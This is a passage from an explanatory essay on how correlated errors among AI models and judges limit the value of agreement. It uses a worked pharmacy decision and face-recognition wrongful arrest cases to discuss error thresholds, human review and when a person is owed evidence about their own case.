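A user can ask several AI models the same question in seconds, so it matters whether they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42%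 and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but the vote couldn't identify which model that was.

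Occasionally the models are right and the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions on the benchmark MMLU-Pro that all 37 models tested got wrong according to the answer key. On a few of them, all or nearly all the models chose the same answer, and the study attributed some of this agreement to flaws in the test. Measured correlations may therefore be somewhat too high.

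Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Small open models were right only about 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with those of leading models.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what a second judge adds when the first is right 92% of the time. (When the two error rates differ, p² becomes pq and p(1 − p) becomes √[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)].)

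| Second judge | How often it agrees | Chance the first is right if they agree | Chance the first is right if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, with independent errors | 85% | 99% | 50% |
| Another leading model | 94% | 95% | 50% |
| Small open model | 65% | 94% | 87% |

If another leading model agrees with the first, the chance that the first is right rises only from 92% to 95%. Agreement from the small model raises it almost as much, even though the small model is wrong a third of the time, because its errors are nearly unrelated to the first model's. But the small model would disagree with about a third of the first model's verdicts, and most of those verdicts would be correct. The other leading model is more useful for warning of possible errors, because its disagreement cuts the chance that the first is right to 50%.

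### Why more judges soon stop helping

If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

*n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]*

independent judges. This is the same adjustment as for benchmark questions made from shared templates. However many judges someone adds, the result never exceeds 1/ρ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. Because the correlation between models was 0.39, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could not raise that figure above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for equally accurate independent judges. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but a user who treated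 a unanimous verdict as near-certain would still be badly overconfident.

It isn't clear how much choosing models from different companies helps. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference on one of their tests, where the correlation was 0.40 between Google's Gemini models and 0.42 between leading models from different companies.

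### Asking the same model again

As with the pharmacy's flags, running one model repeatedly can reveal random slips but not consistent mistakes, and a majority vote doesn't change that. Suppose a model answering a yes-or-no question has a 70% chance of being right on each run. A majority vote of five runs is right 84% of the time, and a vote of 51 runs is almost always right. But if the chance on each run is 40%, the five-run vote is right 32% of the time and the 51-run vote about 7%.

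Changing the prompt or settings may not help much either. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues in which code written by a language model was less varied than the code the model was trained on. Neither different prompts nor a higher temperature (a setting that makes output more random) solved the problem.

### Finding the unreliable unanimous verdicts

Counting votes can't distinguish a correct unanimous verdict from a wrong one. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) look for other signs that a verdict may be wrong. They had panels of 5 to 17 models choose between two options on each item of five benchmarks, then gave every verdict a risk score without using the answer key.

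The score combines up to three signals. The first is how close the panel's overall preference is to an even split, after a statistical model adjusts for each judge's tendencies. The second is high when a judge's confidence is low or differs from what the other judges' answers predict. The third is how much the judges' preferences tend to shift when the two options swap places or the instructions change, since a preference that depends on the order of the options probably doesn't reflect their quality. This third signal is available for three of the benchmarks.

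On one item from Chatbot Arena, a collection of chatbot responses that people have compared, every judge chose response A, but the human label was response B. A vote count would have shown no sign of risk. The third signal, the judges' sensitivity to the order of the responses, was as high as on any item in the reference set, and the score marked the verdict for human review. The label records a person's preference, so it is less certain than an answer key, but the order sensitivity was a good reason to look again.

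Dropping the riskiest 20% of verdicts raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points across the benchmarks and five ways of combining votes. Dropping the riskiest half raised it by 12.2 points. With majority voting, the average error rate was about 27% for all verdicts and 14.7% for the half with the lowest risk scores. A simpler method, averaging the judges' probabilities and keeping the half with the clearest preferences, had an error rate of 17.4%, so much of the gain doesn't require the full method. An error rate of 14.7% is still far too high for someone who has to act on a single verdict, so the risk score is more useful for deciding which verdicts people should review first.

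### People reviewing AI output

Human reviewers have different training from a model, so their errors might be less correlated with its errors. But they usually see the model's answer before forming their own. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested the effect of this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on a standard scale and showing them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen these ratings themselves and deliberately made 12 of the 40 wrong.

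| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated more than half of the images incorrectly when the system's suggestion was wrong. Experience helped, but a hospital could not have relied on its radiologists to catch the system's errors. Real systems may also be wrong less than 30% of the time, which could make reviewers less watchful.

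### Making a second opinion more informative

The pharmacists in the invented hospital can reduce the correlation by giving the reviewer different information, such as the original paper instead of the smudged scan that the model read.

Checking an answer with a different method helps when the information is correct but the reasoning is wrong. Two language models may have learned the same mistaken dose from the same websites. A pharmacist or a simple program that calculates the dose from the child's weight and the manufacturer's instructions is unlikely to repeat that mistake.

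The reviewer should also write down an answer before seeing the model's. This takes longer than approving an answer already on the screen, and doing it for all 9,707 clearances would mean screening nearly every prescription by hand again. The pharmacists could reserve it for the most dangerous drugs and a random sample of the rest.

The pharmacists can measure how well any of these reviews works by giving reviewers outputs known to be wrong and finding the share they approve. A reviewer's overall error rate isn't enough, because most of the model's outputs are right and easy to approve. If reviewers approve 30 of 100 wrong outputs, their approval has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The 203 mistakes from the original trial would be better test cases than invented ones because they are the kind the model really makes, although only 5 are missed overdoses.

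## How does the evidence combine in one decision?

A passed check or a reviewer's approval makes an error less likely, but to decide whether to hand over the medicine, the pharmacist also needs to know how small the chance of error must be.

### How low is low enough?

Suppose acting on an output gains G if the output is right and loses L if it is wrong, while not acting is worth zero. If the chance of error is e, acting is worth (1 − e)G − eL on average. That is more than zero when

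*e < G / (G + L)*

If a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, the threshold is 50%. If a mistake does 999 times as much harm (L = 999G), the threshold is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%.

No test can determine G and L. A pharmacist who adopts the 0.1% threshold is making the value judgement that the harm of poisoning one patient equals the benefit of treating 999 others.

Not acting also rarely has a value of exactly zero. If going without the drug harms the patient by C, the threshold becomes (G + C)/(G + L). If L is still 999G and C is 9G, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 1%. A patient with a dangerous infection can therefore reasonably accept a riskier prescription than a patient with a mild rash.

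### One prescription from start to finish

In the invented hospital, the model has just cleared a prescription, and the pharmacist uses the 0.1% threshold. In the original trial, 0.05% of clearances were wrong, so going by the general rate, she should dispense. But that rate is based on only five errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02% to 0.12%, so the true rate could be slightly above the threshold.

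This patient also takes a drug that regulators approved a few months ago and that hardly anyone in the trial took. Suppose the pharmacists have since checked 500 clearances for patients on newly approved drugs and found 10 wrong. That 2% error rate is twenty times the threshold, so the pharmacist shouldn't dispense based on the model's clearance alone.

She can look the combination up in a drug database. In validation tests, the database missed 10% of dangerous combinations and flagged 5% of safe ones. If it doesn't flag this combination, the likelihood ratio for danger is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105, and the odds of danger fall from 1:49 to about 1:466. The chance of danger is now 0.21%, still twice the threshold. If a second database with the same error rates doesn't flag it either, the chance falls to about 0.02%, provided the two databases' errors are independent.

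The table follows 100,000 such clearances.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the model | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% |
| Also passed by one database | 200 | 93,100 | 0.21% |
| Also passed by both | 20 | 88,445 | 0.02% |

Together, the two databases hold back 11,535 prescriptions, of which 1,980 are dangerous. Staff would have to phone a doctor about all 11,535, and roughly five in six calls would be unnecessary.

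Each number in this calculation rests on a different kind of evidence.

| Number | Where it comes from | What could spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.1% | A judgement about benefit and harm | Leaving out the cost of not treating |
| 0.05% for all clearances | A general test | This patient is unlike those in the test |
| 2% for newly approved drugs | A test matched to the case | Only 10 errors to count |
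| 10% missed, 5% false alarms | Validation of the database | It may do worse on new drugs |
| 0.02% after both checks | Multiplication | The databases may share mistakes |

The 2% error rate is based on a small number of errors, and its confidence interval extends up to 3.6%. Even if the true rate is 3.6%, two independent checks reduce the risk to 0.04%.

A mistake that both databases share does much more damage. Both may take their data from the same manufacturer, so a combination absent from one is often absent from the other. If the second database misses half of what the first one missed, 100 dangerous prescriptions get through instead of 20, and the risk rises to 0.11%, back above the threshold. To keep the risk from exceeding the threshold, the second database has to catch at least 56% of the dangerous combinations the first one missed. This means the correlation between their errors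 can be no higher than about 0.38, a limit that some pairs of leading AI models exceed.

The first database, like the model, may also have little information about a drug that came out this year. If it misses half of the dangerous combinations involving new drugs, instead of 10%, finding no warning there lowers the risk only from 2% to 1.1%.

The pharmacists can test for shared mistakes with fairly little testing, by collecting dangerous combinations that the model and the first database both passed and running them through the second database. If the second database caught six out of six, they could be 95% confident that it catches more than the 56% needed. Showing directly that the whole procedure is wrong less than 0.1% of the time would take about 3,000 prescriptions without an error. Splitting the problem into steps saves a lot of testing, but only if every other number in the table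 is sound.

### A face recognition match

Police who use face recognition make a similar decision, about an arrest rather than a prescription. The program turns a photograph of an unknown person into a string of numbers, compares it with the strings for millions of stored photographs, and lists the most similar faces.

The best programs seldom miss on good photographs. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for the Japanese company NEC in tests by NIST, the US standards institute. In NIST's August 2025 report, the American company ROC did about as well or better at finding people from immigration lanes and traveller kiosks among 1.6 million faces. Biometric Update gives ROC's miss rate as just below 0.001 percent, but that figure is probably a proportion, which would make the rate just below 0.1%.

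A miss rate describes only searches for people whose photograph is in the database. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) distinguishes identification, in which the program returns only faces above a set similarity, from investigation, in which that threshold is zero. An investigative search returns the nearest faces no matter how weak the resemblance, so if the culprit isn't in the database, every name on the list is wrong.

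Suppose police run 100 searches and the culprit is in the database for 60 of them. A program that never missed would put the right person first 60 times and an innocent person first 40 times. Its miss rate would be zero, but 40% of its top candidates would be wrong. Police seldom know how likely the culprit is to be in the database, so they can't work out that percentage for their own searches.

A larger database is more likely to contain the culprit, but searching it also turns up closer lookalikes. Florida's system held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for Robert Dillon, who is suing over his arrest. If photographs of two different people had a one in a million chance of passing as the same face, one search of that database would turn up about 38 wrong images.

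A poor photograph makes this worse. Blur, shadow or an odd angle removes the details that distinguish the culprit from people who resemble him, so his score drops and strangers rank above him. Stored photographs are mostly licence pictures and mugshots, taken from the front in good light, while police often search with a frame from a security camera. If the program ranks the culprit first in only 70% of the searches where he is present, 58 of the 100 top candidates are innocent.

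The program's score measures how close two strings of numbers are, not the chance that a match is right. As Dillon points out in the complaint, a 93% score doesn't mean a 93% probability. Police in Reno arrested the wrong man, Jason Killinger, in 2023 after a casino's system labeled him a "100 percent match", as Wilkins reports in *Man Suing City After AI Camera Flags Him For Wrongful Arrest*.

### Robert Williams

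In 2018 a man stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Police had blurry stills from the store's camera, and a face recognition search linked them to an outdated driver's licence photograph of Robert Williams.

Detectives put his photograph in a lineup of six. Kashmir Hill reported in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020) that the person who picked him out worked for the store's security contractor and had seen the theft only in the footage. Police used the match and the lineup to obtain a warrant, and in January 2020 they arrested him at home in front of his wife and young daughters. He then spent 30 hours in an overcrowded cell, sleeping on a cement floor, according to Metro Times. When detectives showed him the stills, he held one beside his face, and it plainly wasn't him. Hill found that around the time of the theft he had posted a video to Instagram while driving home from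 work, but nobody had asked him where he was.

The lineup mostly repeated the evidence from the search, which had picked Williams because he resembled the man in the footage. The other five photographs had not been chosen that way. Suppose a witness picks the culprit 60% of the time when he is in the lineup, and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. Being picked then has a likelihood ratio of 6, and would raise the chance of guilt for the top candidates in the poor-photograph example from 42% to 81%. If the innocent suspects are lookalikes whom witnesses pick 50% of the time, the ratio is 1.2 and the chance rises only to 46%.

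Detroit paid Williams $300,000 in 2024 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*) and agreed to change its rules. Under the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024), police may not hold a lineup based on a match alone, and a match plus a lineup is never enough for a warrant. A detective must document other evidence and get two supervisors to sign off. The analyst must also record the quality of the image and how many other photographs of the same person were in the database but did not come up in the search. That count is good evidence about the particular match, because if the database held five photographs of a man and only one came up, the resemblance may be due more to that photograph than to his face.

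### The cases since then

The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (June 2026) counted 15 known wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States. The true number is higher. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, described the arrest of a 38-year-old man in Jacksonville. In November, a Kentucky court ruled on the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom the ACLU had not named. People charged on the basis of a match may also never learn that one was used.

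In several recent cases, the police had, or could easily have obtained, evidence that pointed away from the suspect. The details come from Yu and Wessler of the ACLU, from Ratanpal's (2026) *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, and from Dillon's complaint, whose allegations no court has yet tested.

| Person | Arrest | Evidence pointing elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Trevis Williams | New York, April 2025 | He was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect |
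| Angela Lipps | Tennessee, July 2025, for bank fraud in North Dakota; six months in jail | Her bank records put her in Tennessee |
| Robert Dillon | Florida, August 2024 | The suspect was a "regular" at a restaurant over 300 miles from his home, and a licence-plate search found no sign of his vehicles nearby |
| Kimberlee Williams | Oklahoma, June 2021, for bank fraud in Maryland; six months in jail (made public in 2026) | Her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma |

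By the ACLU's count, a witness wrongly picked the lookalike from a photo array in more than half of the 15 cases. In one such case, Florida authorities extradited Jalil Richardson from North Carolina and jailed him for nearly three months before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.

We can't calculate an error rate from these cases, because nobody has published the number of searches or arrests they came from. They could be 15 mistakes in a few hundred arrests or in many thousands. They do show that a written warning offers little protection. The police in Jacksonville Beach, who sought Dillon's arrest, already had a rule that matches were only investigative leads.

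In the clearest ruling so far, Judge Chad Meredith held in Osorio's case that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling only lets the lawsuit continue, and the detective denies wrongdoing. But an Ohio appeals court in September 2025 reversed an order suppressing the evidence in *State v. Tolbert*, where a detective had not disclosed a match when seeking a warrant, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*.

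### The case for going by the general rate

Hospitals and police forces make thousands of decisions, and a policy with fewer errors overall harms fewer people. Someone who insists on special treatment for one case may be asking for a worse policy. The alternative to the model is usually a person, and people make many mistakes too.

In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies in medicine and psychology that compared expert judgement with formulas and statistical rules. The formulas and rules were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in a third to nearly half of the studies, while experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%.

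People are not especially good at matching faces either. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues asked people to find a target in lists of candidates from a passport system. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, and both groups were wrong about half the time. Specialist examiners did about 20 percentage points better. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Jonathon Phillips and colleagues tested people and programs on 20 difficult pairs of photographs. The typical examiner had an AUROC of 0.93, the typical student 0.68 and the best program 0.96. One examiner combined with that program did better than two examiners together. This is a good reason to use the program, but the test only compared given pairs of photographs,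 and a police search of millions of faces is much harder.

Overriding a good model is risky too. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer who reverses 50 answers at random will on average correct one mistake and create 49, so the error rate goes from 2% to 6.8%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, reversing an answer makes sense only when it is more likely wrong than right. The odds that an answer is wrong start at 1 to 49, so the reviewer needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 49, and a bad feeling about the answer is very unlikely to be such strong evidence.

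Studies of real overrides mostly support this worry. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made more use of relevant information it lacked and reacted less to striking details. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that used a job test and found that managers who more often overruled the test ended up with workers who left sooner.

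*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) provides some evidence on the other side. It studied a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Unlike the radiologists who followed false AI suggestions on breast X-rays, these workers had other information about the people they were assessing.

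### When is someone owed evidence about their own case?

In the override studies, people replaced the model's answer with their own. Holding an output back until someone has checked it needs far less justification. The pharmacist needs only to believe that the clearance has more than a 0.1% chance of being wrong. At 2%, dispensing without a check is worth −19G on average, and refusing to dispense is worth nothing. A phone call that settles the question is worth 0.98G on average, because she can then treat the 98% of patients whose prescriptions are safe. She should call if the burden of calling is less than that.

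The argument from bulk decisions also works best when the same people bear the gains and the losses. Every pharmacy patient runs a small risk from a wrong clearance and benefits from quicker service. In policing, the public gets most of the benefit of a solved crime, while all the harm from a false match falls on one person who never agreed to the search. A good average result for the city therefore doesn't by itself justify what happened to Williams.

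A person is therefore owed evidence about their own case when a wrong output would seriously harm them and nobody can show that the error rate for similar cases is below the threshold implied by that harm. A missing error rate should count against acting, because the people who want to act were the ones who could have measured it. Detroit's police had no error rate for arrests based on blurry stills. Even if they had considered a wrongful arrest only as bad as a correct one was good, which would set the threshold at 50%, they could not have shown that the match met it.

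The evidence also has to be able to clear the person if the output is wrong. A lineup built around a lookalike mostly can't do that, but an alibi, a height measurement or a licence-plate search can. These checks were a small burden compared with six months in jail. The judge who signs the warrant needs to know what they showed and that the suspect's name came from a face search.

If a mistake would be small or easy to undo, the model's general error rate is enough to go on. For example, a model can move a prescription up a pharmacist's review queue without evidence about that particular output. In an emergency, there may be no time to gather such evidence. The doctor should then follow whichever available source has the lowest error rate, which may well be the model, and check afterwards while the treatment can still be changed.

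Some errors stay hidden unless somebody reviews past cases. Fortune (2024) reported that Detroit agreed to review cases from 2017 to 2023 in which police had used face recognition, and to notify a prosecutor whenever it found an arrest made without independent evidence.
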